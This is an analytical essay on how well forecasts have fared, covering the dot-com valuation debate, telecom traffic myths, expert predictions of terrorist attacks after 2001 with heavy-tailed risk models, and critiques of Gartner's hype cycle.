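Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi, two financial economists, argued in 2006 that Nasdaq prices at the peak may have been reasonable. Their argument depends on compound growth. If a company's profits are certain to grow by 20% a year for ten years, they will end up 6.2 times as large. If the growth rate is instead equally likely to be 0% or 40%, the average rate is still 20%, but profits will either stay the same or grow to 29 times their original size, an average of 15 times. An investor who cares only about the average should pay more than twice as much for the uncertain company.

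Half of such companies then go nowhere, and their shares collapse once that becomes clear, although nobody made a mistake. Pastor and Veronesi calculated that the uncertainty needed to explain the Nasdaq's peak was high but plausible, and that it also fitted the violent swings in its prices. *Internet Bubble* recounts that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, similarly told a Senate committee in April 2000 that nobody can identify a bubble for certain until afterwards.

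The rival explanation, proposed by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny in 1994, is that investors project a company's recent performance into the future, pay too much for it, and earn poor returns when its growth returns to normal. Barmpoutis presents his results as support for this, but the support is weaker than it looks. In the example above, a rational analyst who forecasts the average outcome will be too high for half the companies and too low for the other half. If the chance of success is slightly smaller, the forecast will be too high for most of them. Median errors therefore can't distinguish rational forecasts from naive extrapolation.

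Returns are a better test, because the average return on a group of shares includes its few huge winners. La Porta found in 1996 that shares with low forecast growth earned more than shares with high forecast growth. If high prices had reflected only uncertainty, the two groups should have earned about the same. Fama and French argue that cheap shares earn more because they are riskier, and economists still disagree about this. Evidence about who was buying suggests excitement but is far from conclusive. *Bubbles and Crashes* reports that customers of E*Trade, a cheap online broker, were over seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as customers of Merrill Lynch.

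The traffic claim is harder to fit into the rational account. In Pastor and Veronesi's model, investors don't know how fast a company will grow, but they do know how fast it is growing now. Telecoms investors overestimated current traffic growth by a factor of six a year, and a free article available from October 1998 would have corrected them. Extrapolation from a false figure therefore looks like the better explanation for fibre companies. The rational account may fit shares in online shops and software companies better, since nobody in 1999 could have known how much Amazon would eventually earn.

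### Which forecasts came true, and for whom

| Outcome | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| On time | One billion Internet users by 2005 | Reached at about that date |
| On time | Personal computers handling 100,000 million instructions a second by 2012 | The fastest desktop chips reached it in about 2011 |
| Late | A paperless office by 2000 | Office paper use kept rising into the early 2000s and was well below its peak by the 2020s |
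| Late, other firms | Satellite broadband everywhere by 2002 | Teledesic, the best-known project, stopped work in 2002; Starlink opened in 2020 |
| Other firms | A pocket computer with maps, mail and photographs (Bill Gates of Microsoft, 1995) | Apple's iPhone, 2007 |
| Other firms | Video on demand from cable and telephone companies (Gates, 1995) | Netflix began streaming in 2007 |
| Failed | Virtual reality headsets in ordinary homes by about 2000 | Still mainly for games and training |
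| Failed | People on Mars by 2020 | Nobody has gone |
| Failed | Traffic doubling every 100 days | Already false in 1997 |

The forecasts that came true late fit the first half of Amara's law. Those that came true on time are more instructive, because two of them appeared in the same Commerce Department report as the traffic claim. Margherio and colleagues based the one about computers on decades of steady improvement in chips. For Internet users, they cited experts who expected growth to slow sharply. The number of users had more than doubled during 1997, but reaching a billion by 2005 required growth of only about 33% a year. Extending the 1997 rate would have put the number of users above the world's population by about 2003.

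Being right about the technology was not enough to make money from it. An investor in 1999 could have ignored the myth of faster growth, correctly expected traffic to double every year, and still seen revenue shrink. When prices fell by 65% a year, twice the traffic at 35% of the price brought in 70% of the previous year's revenue. A more accurate forecast of falling transmission costs made the business look worse, unless demand grew much faster than it did.

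Traffic was a poor guide to revenue. At the end of 2000, American mobile phones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month, while the Internet backbones carried 20,000 to 35,000. Yet mobile phone companies took in $49 billion that year and Internet providers less than $25 billion, because people would pay far more per byte for mobile calls.

Global Crossing, which laid a cable under the Atlantic, is the clearest case of a company that forecast demand correctly and failed. Odlyzko learned from litigation after the crash that its business plan had assumed demand would double each year, as it did. The plan also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, the ships and the permits. But the belief in far faster growth attracted a crowd of competitors with plenty of money, and prices collapsed. (Global Crossing also expanded expensively on land, and later distorted its accounts.)

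An investor could choose the right company and still do badly for years. Supporters of the "first mover" theory held that whoever entered a market first would dominate it, so almost no price was too high. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, reports research showing that early entrants may win a larger share of the market but don't systematically earn higher profits or survive longer. Amazon came to dominate online shopping, although it made no full-year profit until 2003. Someone who bought its shares at their peak in December 1999 did not break even until October 2009.

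## Case history: terrorism forecasts after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners, flew three of them into buildings and killed nearly 3,000 people. They had found a new use for an existing technology, and forecasters treated their success as the first of a series, much as others had treated the Moon landing. Many of the forecasts that followed were directly about technology, because they predicted whether and how soon terrorists would get nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The forecasts are also easier to score than those about space or the Internet, since many gave probabilities and deadlines, and nearly all the deadlines have passed.

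The first official warnings contained no numbers. *The curse of the Black Swan* (Mueller and Stewart, 2016) quotes the journalist Jane Mayer, who wrote that the one thing nearly all American intelligence officials felt sure of in the months after 11 September was that a second wave of worse attacks was imminent. *Is nuclear terrorism the ultimate preventable catastrophe?* (Allison, 2004) reported that the CIA expected another major attack before the presidential election on 2 November 2004. Neither prediction came true.

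### Forecasts with numbers and deadlines

In November 2001 Jennifer Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff surveyed 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. On average, people put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 21%, and the average American's at about 48%. The second figure would have meant more than 130 million casualties. In an experiment within the survey, prompting people to feel fear raised their estimates and prompting them to feel anger lowered them.

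Experts gave lower figures. Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in arms control and security in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. One question, quoted in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years.

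For the Terrorism Index, a series of online surveys, *Foreign Policy* magazine and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, asked more than 100 security experts whether particular attacks were likely or certain. The organisers chose the participants and weighted the answers so that liberals and conservatives counted equally. *How Safe is America from a Terrorist Attack?* (Center for American Progress) contains some of the 2006 results, and *The Terrorism Index 2008* (*Foreign Policy*, 2008) the later ones.

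Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, predicted in a 2004 book that terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within a decade. He then bet $51 against colleagues' $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014. Allison (2018) reports in the article *Nuclear Terrorism* that he lost the bets and renewed the forecast for the next decade.

Allison also served on a congressional commission that made a similar prediction in December 2008 about weapons of mass destruction in general. The commission's progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, repeats the prediction. According to the Arms Control Association, another member, Henry Sokolski, criticised it, and the Cato Institute complained that in more than 100 pages the commission never explained how it had reached its prediction.

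| Date | Forecaster | Event and deadline | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 973 Americans | Average American hurt by terrorists within a year | 48% (mean) | Almost nobody |
| 2004 | Allison | Terrorist nuclear explosion anywhere by end of 2014 | 51% | None |
| 2004–05 | 85 arms experts | Nuclear attack anywhere within 10 years | Mean 29%, median 20% | None |
| 2004–05 | Same | Major biological attack, numerous deaths, 10 years | Mean 33%, median 20% | None |
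| 2004–05 | Same | Major chemical attack, numerous deaths, 10 years | Mean 31%, median 15% | None |
| 2004–05 | Same | "Dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city, 10 years | Mean 40%, median 40% | None |
| 2006 | 116 security experts | Attack on the US like London's in 2005, by end of 2006 | 57% said likely or certain | None |
| 2006 | Same | Attack on the scale of 11 September within 5 years | 79% said likely or certain | None |
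| 2008 | 117 security experts | Attack on the scale of 11 September within 10 years | 71% said likely or certain | None |
| 2008 | Same | Attack like Madrid's or London's within 10 years | 85% expected it | Yes abroad; nearly in the US (Orlando, 2016, 49 dead) |
| 2008 | Congressional commission | Terrorists use a weapon of mass destruction anywhere by end of 2013 | More likely than not | None on the scale it feared |
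| 2018 | Allison | Terrorist nuclear explosion anywhere by end of 2024 | 51% or more | None |

The Terrorism Index percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities, but they suggest that the experts paid little attention to the deadline. In 2006, slightly more than 80% expected an attack on the scale of 11 September within ten years, and 79% expected one within five. If attacks come at a constant rate, an expert who puts the ten-year chance at just over 50% should put the five-year chance at about 30%. Either nearly all the experts who expected an attack put the ten-year chance far above 50%, or the time limit hardly affected their answers.

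Lugar's experts did better than the column of failures suggests. Their average answers implied about a 20% chance that none of the four kinds of attack would happen in ten years, if the risks were independent. Lugar warned that they weren't, and put the combined risk as high as 70%, which would leave a 30% chance of no attack. By these estimates, a decade without any of the attacks was unlikely but not astonishing. Booker, Baxter and Scouras reported in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) that a second such decade had almost passed. If the risks stayed the same, the chance of two such decades was between 4% and 9%.

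The survey's forecast of new nuclear powers is easier to judge because the experts gave a number of countries. The median expert expected two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea has become a nuclear power since then, with a test in 2006, so the forecast was too high by one country at five years, three at ten and five at twenty.

Booker and colleagues also noticed that unusually many answers fell between 50% and 59%, probably because many experts wrote 50%. People often answer 50% when they have no idea, which would raise the average for any event whose true chance is small. The medians are therefore a better guide, but they were still far too high if the true chances were a few per cent.

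The numbers grew more alarming as others repeated them. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) include an appendix on how people had cited the survey. It lists a news post whose headline gave a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, although Lugar's 70% covered every kind of weapon and attacker. Another writer reported the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world as the chance of one on the United States.

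The sample may have made the forecasts too high as well. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), Michael Krepon, one of the 85 respondents, endorsed the political scientist Richard Betts's explanation that the people who study the question are the ones inclined to worry about it. The surveys also aren't independent, because at least eight people, including the former CIA director James Woolsey, answered both Lugar's questions and the 2006 index.

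### Harbinger or aberration

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, asked in a 2002 article whether the attack was a "harbinger or aberration". Because he asked before anyone could know the answer, his argument carries more weight than a critique written after a quiet decade would.

Mueller and Stewart define a harbinger as an event that shows similar events to be much more likely than people thought, so that a large and costly response makes sense. They define an aberration as an event that leaves similar events as unlikely as they were before, so that a modest response makes sense. They argue that people tend to take shocking events for harbingers even when they are aberrations. After Pearl Harbor, Americans assumed there would be many more such attacks, but none came.

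They also argue that the size of a reaction depends little on the size of the event. In 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada and killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Canada lost almost the same share of its population as the United States did on 11 September 2001. It tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, and Sikh terrorism eventually died down.

Many Americans expected another 11 September for years, though no attack on that scale followed. In the days after the attacks, about 75% of Americans thought another attack costing large numbers of American lives was very or somewhat likely in the "near future", and the share was about the same more than a decade later. The share who worried that terrorists might harm them or their family also hardly changed, staying around 40%. Mueller and Stewart put an American's yearly chance of being killed by a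 terrorist at about one in four million, even counting the deaths in 2001.

This pattern doesn't fit diagnostic expectations, in which people overshoot after news and then correct themselves once the news stops. It is closer to how people would behave if they greatly overestimated how long a danger will last. But the question had no deadline, so no quiet period could strictly prove anybody wrong, and it measured worry rather than probability.

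Allison kept his estimate after losing his bets, arguing that if a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, one tail proves very little. He thought that refuting him would take a lifetime of quiet decades. This would be a good defence if everyone knew how the coin was weighted, but people disagreed about the weighting. Suppose somebody in 2004 thought Allison's 51% and a sceptic's 1% were equally likely to be right. A quiet decade is about twice as likely if the sceptic is right, so that person should be 67% confident in the sceptic after one quiet decade and 80% confident after two.

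Mueller's argument has weaknesses too. He and Stewart reason that events like the 11 September attack are more likely to be aberrations because they are outliers, but they still need to show that the attack was an outlier. They also count the 1983 truck bombing that killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon among the shocks with few lasting consequences. But suicide bombing spread to many other conflicts over the next two decades, so that attack was a harbinger of how terrorists would fight.

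### Did prevention defeat the forecasts?

People may have prevented the predicted attacks by acting on the warnings. Allison's 2004 forecast assumed no significant new preventive action, but a great deal followed. According to his 2018 account, the United States and its partners killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, destroyed its training camps, removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries, and closed or converted more than 50 research reactors that had used highly enriched uranium.

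In some cases, the evidence for prevention is good. When the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991, it had some 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons spread over 14 republics, and Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, said that even 99% success in controlling the stockpile could leave 250 weapons loose. With American money and help, Russia took back the tactical weapons. The weapons and their locations were known, so anyone can trace how the danger was removed. In 2006 British police broke up a plot to blow up several airliners over the Atlantic, which could have killed well over a thousand people.

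Prevention is a less convincing defence of the forecasts in general, because most of the forecasters already knew about it. Trade Arabia's *Experts see more dangerous world for Americans* (2007) reports that a majority of the 108 experts in that year's Terrorism Index expected another attack on the scale of 11 September within a decade, despite substantial improvements in American security and intelligence. After listing the preventive measures, Allison gave the next decade the same odds as the last. He thought that new dangers, such as North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of nuclear cooperation with Russia, had offset the gains. If they had, prevention can't also explain why his first forecast failed.

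Allison also admits that terrorists still had plenty of opportunities. Assault rifles were easy to buy, crowds were everywhere, and American wars had given more people a motive. He thinks terrorists mainly lacked organisational skill. He attributes the 2001 attacks largely to one exceptional planner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, and al-Qaeda's later advances in bomb-making to another man. If he is right, the attacks were much stronger evidence of one planner's ability than of what terrorists in general could do.

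The success of the attacks also removed some of the conditions that had made it possible. The hijackers relied on passengers believing they would survive if they stayed in their seats. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes and fought back that morning. The Moon landing similarly ended the space race that had motivated its funding.

### A quiet period when attack sizes are heavy-tailed

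Another reply to Mueller is that very large attacks are so rare that a few decades without one provide little evidence about how likely they are. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the probability of such attacks from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks around the world between 1968 and 2007.

The sizes of these attacks are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme cases are much commoner than they would be for something like human height. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the numbers fit a power law, in which the share of attacks with at least x deaths is proportional to

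x^(−1.4)

Each time the death toll doubles, attacks become about 2.6 times rarer, whether the increase is from 10 to 20 deaths or from 500 to 1,000. Their frequency never drops suddenly to zero as the toll rises, so a large number of small attacks implies a few enormous ones.

Clauset and Woodard removed the 2001 attack before fitting the curve, so that it couldn't inflate the result. The largest attack left was a truck bombing at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, which killed about 500 people. They then estimated the chance that any one deadly attack would kill at least 2,749 people, the toll they used for New York, at about 1 in 37,000. Over all 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is

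1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 30%

Other curves fitted the data about as well and gave lower probabilities, while letting the starting point of the tail vary gave a higher one. The estimates ranged from 11% to 35% over the forty years, or about 3% to 10% a decade. On this evidence, the attack was rare but not wildly improbable.

For 2012 to 2021, the forecast depended on how common terrorism would be.

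| Deadly attacks a year worldwide | Chance of at least one attack as large as New York's, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|
| About 400 (as in 1998–2002) | 4–12% |
| About 2,000 (as in 2007) | 19–46% |
| About 10,000 | 64–94% |

No such attack occurred. Terrorism became much more frequent around 2014, when Islamic State was seizing territory in Iraq and Syria, so the forecast in the middle row, which assumes the 2007 level, was probably too low for part of the decade. Even so, one decade without such an attack is only weak evidence against this model, and to that extent the reply is right.

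Most of the experts called an attack on the scale of 11 September likely, but Clauset and Woodard's model supports that only if terrorism becomes several times more common than it was in 2007. The model also covers the whole world, and attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan account for most of the rise in terrorism after 2002, so the chance of such an attack on the United States must be lower. Chemical and biological attacks could kill many people, but they have been so rare at every size that Clauset and Woodard found they added little to the risk.

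The calculation relies on the questionable assumption that all attacks come from one unchanging process, so that a bombing in Baghdad is evidence about attacks in New York. Clauset and Woodard say this can't hold over very long periods. In an editorial introducing a published debate on the paper, Paddock (2013) notes that critics questioned both the model of extreme events and the claim that attacks are independent. The data also can't show whether the curve holds beyond the largest attack on record, which matters for estimating the risk of a nuclear attack.

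If the model is roughly right, the chance of a very large attack was about the same before and after 2001, at a few per cent a decade in ordinary times, so both of Mueller's labels are misleading. His practical advice, to keep treating such an attack as unlikely, still holds.

### The danger that people underrated before 2001

Clauset and Woodard got a similar result when they used only the attacks up to 1998. Anyone with those data could have worked out, three years in advance, that an attack several times larger than any on record was a realistic possibility.

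More specific signs also preceded the attacks. In 1994 hijackers seized an airliner, and many people believed they meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, two American embassies in Africa in 1998 and the warship USS *Cole* in 2000. Each time, the American response was limited. A suitcase bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, but the United States began screening all checked bags only after 2001.

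Mueller and Stewart think these mild responses were mostly reasonable. A modest response can be right for a small risk, but a chance of several per cent per decade that thousands of people would die was a good reason to screen luggage.

People may have underrated the danger of terrorism before 2001 and overrated it afterwards because they judged it by the most striking recent example. With heavy-tailed events, the worst case in recent memory is usually much smaller than the worst that could happen, so people who rely on it underestimate the risk most of the time. People on flood plains made this mistake when they prepared only for the worst flood they remembered. A record-breaking attack becomes the new example, and people then expect more like it, although the next large attack will probably be far smaller. As the calculation for a single rare event showed, one attack can justify a much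 higher estimate of the risk even if a decade without another is still more likely than not.

This explanation fits the history, but the evidence for it is thin. The expert surveys all date from after 2001, so they can't show that the people who were too worried afterwards had been too calm before.

### What later attacks did to the forecasts

Later attacks were mostly much smaller, but they helped sustain the expectation of a huge one. Of the experts surveyed for the 2006 index, 57% expected an attack on the United States within months like the one in London, which had killed 52 people in July 2005. Attacks linked to Islamic State, from Istanbul to Orlando, again raised fears of another 11 September. These smaller attacks were good evidence that terrorism would continue, but they revealed little about the likelihood of one fifty times larger.

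Vague forecasts were easier to fulfil. In *The FP Survey* (Bergen, 2011), experts judged the United States only slightly safer than ten years earlier, and Salon (2011) reports that a strong majority predicted another attack in the United States or Europe within a year. That July a far-right Norwegian killed 77 people, which fulfilled the prediction, although the survey was about al-Qaeda and its allies.

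On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel, in one of the deadliest attacks since 11 September 2001. They used thousands of fighters from a territory that Hamas governed, rather than a small cell or an unconventional weapon. A heavy-tailed model predicts occasional attacks of that size. Mueller and Stewart had written in 2016 that scarcely any terrorist act had done even a tenth as much damage as the 2001 attacks. The 2023 attack killed about 40% as many people as those attacks did.

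Americans' fear of terrorism has begun to fade, though very slowly. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that experts still rated a mass-casualty attack on the United States or an ally as moderately likely in 2019. The share of Americans who call terrorism a major threat fell by nine points between March 2020 and 2025, according to the Pew Research Center (2025). The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in July 2025 that terrorism remained a top concern. In *After ISIL, How Likely is Another 9/11?* (The Hill, July 2018), Allison wrote that "in the shock of 9/11" analysts may have overestimated the chance of another attack on that scale. Less than two months earlier, he had published his second forecast of nuclear terrorism, which also failed.

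## Attention data: do technologies follow a hype curve?

The case histories rely on the forecasts of particular people. Data on news stories and web searches measure attention to far more technologies. Gartner, an American consulting firm, claims that such attention follows a "hype cycle", in which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse and then partly recover. If this is right, forecasts made near the peak should be too high and those made after the collapse too low. Anyone who knew where a technology stood on the curve would know which way to correct the popular forecast.

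### Gartner's model

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the hype curve in 1995 for a single research note. She borrowed the style of its labels from *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's allegory of a religious journey. Clients kept asking for updates, and by 2019 Gartner was publishing about 100 charts a year on some 1,900 technologies, according to *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019).

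The table follows the account by Linden and Fenn (2003) in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*.

| Phase | What happens | Share of intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, but only prototypes exist | None |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | The press is excited, and the first products are expensive and hard to use | Almost none |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Early trials fail publicly, and suppliers merge or close | Under 5% |
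| Slope of Enlightenment | Better products appear, and companies learn where the technology is useful | From under 5% to about 30% |
| Plateau of Productivity | Mainstream companies adopt it | From about 30% |

The hype curve is the sum of a bell curve for excitement, which rises and falls quickly, and an S-curve for the technology's maturity. In the trough, the excitement has gone but the technology isn't yet good enough to attract attention on its merits. Linden and Fenn expected most technologies to follow this path because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". Like Amara's law, the curve includes an early overestimate, but it ends with realistic expectations rather than underestimates.

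Linden and Fenn allowed for many exceptions. In their model, a normal technology takes five to eight years to pass through the phases, and a slow one takes one or two decades. Fast ones, such as text messaging, take two to four years and skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including artificial intelligence, go through the cycle repeatedly, "ghosts" work but attract too few users, and others become extinct. With this many categories, hardly any single technology's history could contradict the model. For example, they listed video on demand as a ghost four years before Netflix began streaming, but they had also said that ghosts sometimes return. Their claim about "most" technologies can still be tested, but only by counting how many follow the curve.

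### How a technology gets its place on the chart

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. They go mainly by excitement in the early phases and by maturity later, when there is more evidence of performance and sales. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists share prices, media mentions and clients' enquiries among the inputs. The analyst responsible for each technology defends its position to colleagues, and as many as 400 people may take part in the negotiations over one chart. No formula turns the inputs into a position, so an outsider with the same data can't check the result.

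Analysts also try never to move a technology backwards, because that would admit a mistake, though in 2024 they did move two kinds of AI service backwards. On at least some charts, they now remove a technology after three years to make room for others. Under these rules, a technology can advance, stay put or disappear, whatever happens to it in the market. Steady progress along Gartner's curve is therefore poor evidence that the curve is right.

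In 2009 Gartner relabelled the vertical axis of its Hype Cycle from "visibility" to "expectations", as ITWeb's *Gartner tweaks Hype Cycle* (2009) reported. The new label is more relevant to forecasting, but it made the chart harder to test, because researchers can't measure expectations by counting news stories. They have to ask people what they expect or collect their forecasts.

### What the tests found

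Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For tidal power, photovoltaics and a type of power plant that turns coal into gas before burning it, they counted news articles to measure visibility and web searches to measure users' interest. After comparing these counts with Gartner's procedure, they wrote, "we must strongly criticize the existing approach", and urged Gartner to base its placements on a mathematical model.

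Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the literature and looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases. As in Steinert's earlier work, they found mismatches between the model and the record. Rather than dismiss hype as imaginary, they proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of a technology's life, without assuming that every technology has all three.

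The news and search comparison covered only three technologies from one sector over seven years, which is too short for a slow technology to complete the curve. It is therefore better evidence against Gartner's way of placing technologies than against the curve itself. For photovoltaics, the long and steady fall in the price of solar modules also gave forecasters a better guide than attention.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, checked the charts more broadly in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Icon Ventures said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well". Of the more than 200 emerging technologies on Gartner's yearly charts since 2000, Mullany found that only a handful, among them cloud computing and 3D printing, had appeared early and then moved through the phases roughly as the model predicts. About 50 appeared in a single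 year and never again.

According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), Mullany also found that the charts missed major technologies even as those technologies were becoming mainstream, and that others improved without attracting attention. Gartner's analysts have since used one of the misses, the smartphone, to warn new colleagues.

These counts probably make the charts look somewhat worse than they were. Some of the 50 may have returned under other names, since Linden and Fenn note that technologies split, merge and disappear into other products. Choosing "major" technologies after the fact also makes it easy to find omissions. But a few renamed entries can't raise a handful out of 200 to a majority, and the rule against moving backwards should have made progress along the curve look more common than it was.

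In August 2024, *The Economist* looked at breakthrough technologies themselves and estimated that only about a fifth of them go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both figures describe the same set, about half of the technologies fell into the trough and 40% of those recovered. The other half either spread without a crash or never got far enough to have one.

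The recovery rate is the most useful number in these studies for a forecaster because it is a base rate. Someone who invested in a collapsed field because Gartner's curve always rises again would be wrong more often than right. The rate depends on how *The Economist* chose its technologies, though, and a list of breakthroughs probably contains too few failures.

Fenn credits a fellow Gartner analyst with using the curve in a 1999 study of electronic business to predict the dot-com crash. That prediction was correct, but the curve predicts a fall for every technology at its peak, so it will be right whenever there is a crash. A fair test has to count its wrong predictions too.

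Academic opinion of the hype cycle has not improved. In *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed the literature and found that academics and industry view the model differently. They credited it with some benefits, but listed flaws in its method and information gathering and said it oversimplifies complex events. They mainly recommended a mathematical version tested against data, which Steinert and Leifer had asked for fifteen years earlier.

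### Models that produce a peak and a collapse

Mathematicians can generate such curves fairly easily, and their models suggest causes for a collapse that have little to do with bad forecasting.

Hashemi and colleagues model collective expectations about a new technology as the number of opinions in a shared queue. New opinions arrive at a steady rate, and all start out enthusiastic. Experts read the opinion that has waited longest. If it has waited less than some critical time, it is still enthusiastic, and they return it to the back of the queue. Otherwise it has turned sceptical, because flaws have had time to come to light, and they throw it away.

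Suppose one opinion arrives each week, the experts read two a week, and opinions turn sceptical after ten weeks. At first the experts return everything they read, so the pool grows by one a week. By week 20 it holds 20 opinions, which take ten weeks to read, so any opinion that now joins the back of the queue will have turned sceptical when it reaches the front. But the experts don't reach the first sceptical opinion until week 30, when the pool has grown to 30. From then on they discard two a week while only one arrives, and by week 50 the pool is down to 10. The size of the swing is

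critical time × reading rate = 10 × 2 = 20

The crash comes from the delay between opinions changing and anyone noticing. It also follows from the assumptions that opinions only turn from enthusiasm to scepticism and that unread sceptical opinions still count as support. The technology's quality doesn't affect the crash, so useful and useless inventions crash in the same way. If the model kept running, the pool would fill and empty forever, so the model doesn't explain the plateau. Hashemi and colleagues consider only one cycle and don't fit it to data. In 2026, Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued that social dynamics alone could also produce the recovery, whether or not the technology improves.

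Hashemi and colleagues also calculated how soon an investor could detect that the peak had passed. An alarm that reacts to small dips will often be false, while a cautious one will be late. If false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately

log(average time between false alarms) − 1.5

in units of time that are longer when the data are noisier. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 2.3 units. The calculation assumes that the investor already knows the normal growth rate and how large a drop to look for, which is seldom true of a new technology.

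In *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, Campani and Vaglio (2014) model attention as papers plus patents. The total number of papers in a new field follows an S-curve, so the number published each year rises and then falls. Patents depend on accumulated knowledge, so the number filed each year is proportional to the total number of papers that existed some years earlier. Adding the two gives a peak from papers followed by a plateau from patents.

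Campani and Vaglio set the highest yearly number of papers to 1 and the plateau of patents to 0.5. With this scaling, their equations imply that the curve falls into a trough and recovers only if the delay before patents is longer than papers take to double three times in the early years. With a delay of six doublings, the curve falls from about 1 to 0.28 and then climbs back to 0.5. With a delay of less than three doublings, it falls from the peak to the plateau and never rises again. The scaling is arbitrary, since nothing determines how many papers equal one patent. If both heights were 1, a delay of two doublings would be enough to produce a trough.

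Campani and Vaglio tested the model on organic light-emitting diodes, which many screens now use. Research took off in 1990 and patents in 1995. Papers peaked and patents levelled off, as the model predicts, but there was no trough, because the delay was too short. Other fields, including giant magnetoresistance, gave very similar results. So the model can produce Gartner's curve, but the main data that Campani and Vaglio used to support it don't have that shape.

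In this model, the number of papers falls because researchers have answered most of the basic questions. It would show the same peak even if every researcher had foreseen the field's development perfectly.

Expectations can also affect the technology itself. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a model in which media attention inflates expectations and adoption funds further development. Its early simulations overshoot, as Gartner's curve does, but the abstract acknowledges that the empirical evidence for hype cycles is mixed.

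### Hype as a way to raise money

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of promises rather than their accuracy. Inventors need money, staff and official support before they can prove that an invention works, and bold promises help to get them. Harro van Lente, who studies how expectations influence technology, describes hype as a resource that gives a new field legitimacy. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes people using hype deliberately to achieve economic, cultural and political aims.

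On this view, publicity can peak even when everyone's private forecasts are accurate. Suppose an investor thinks that each of ten companies has a one-in-ten chance of success, and that a success will return thirty times the stake. Investing one million dollars in each is a good bet, because the expected return on the ten million is thirty million. Every company tells the press that it will transform its industry. If nine fail, the newspapers report a collapse, although the investor's forecast was accurate.

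A real example comes from the Internet boom, when some network engineers privately disbelieved the famous traffic figure but did not say so publicly. Anyone who inferred their beliefs from press coverage would have been wrong.

However, hype can raise money only if somebody believes it or thinks that others will. John Maynard Keynes described the second possibility in 1936, when he compared investing to guessing what average opinion will expect average opinion to be. A buyer who plans to sell before the collapse doesn't need to believe the forecast. But somebody has to own the shares at the end, and unless all of these last owners knowingly gambled, some of them overestimated something. In the sociological account, then, part of the audience made the error, rather than the promoters. Publicity alone is not enough to measure how large that part was. Internal budgets or insiders' sales of their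 own shares would be better evidence.

Belsunces Gonçalves also explains why some promises never seem to reach a trough. "Deep hype" is the promise of transforming civilisation at some undefined time, so no deadline passes and nothing visibly fails. Promises with vague uses also survive disappointment better than narrow ones, because promoters can attach them to a new purpose. If so, whether attention collapses depends partly on how precisely people worded their promises, and attention to the least testable forecasts may follow the smoothest curves.

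Gartner's charts may affect the attention they describe. The University of Edinburgh Business School reports that the charts influence when companies invest, how governments set funding priorities and which start-ups people find credible. Some large American banks have used them to allocate innovation budgets. If investors withdraw from a technology because Gartner has placed it at the peak, the fall that follows is not independent evidence for the curve.

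### What counts of talk can show about forecasts

A news story about a failed trial adds as much to a count of coverage as one about a success. A fall in coverage is also ambiguous. Linden and Fenn themselves say that hype disappears once a technology has millions of users, and newspapers seldom write about either email or a failed gadget, because neither is news. Without usage figures, counts therefore can't distinguish a technology that failed to meet its forecast from one that met it and became ordinary.

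Results also depend on the search term. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) puts 16 published illustrations of AI's booms and busts on a common scale from −10 to +10. The illustrations generally show a slump from 1995 to 2010. But research on the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by programs that would act on people's behalf, boomed between 2000 and 2010. None of the 16 includes this boom, probably because researchers classified the work under the web rather than AI.

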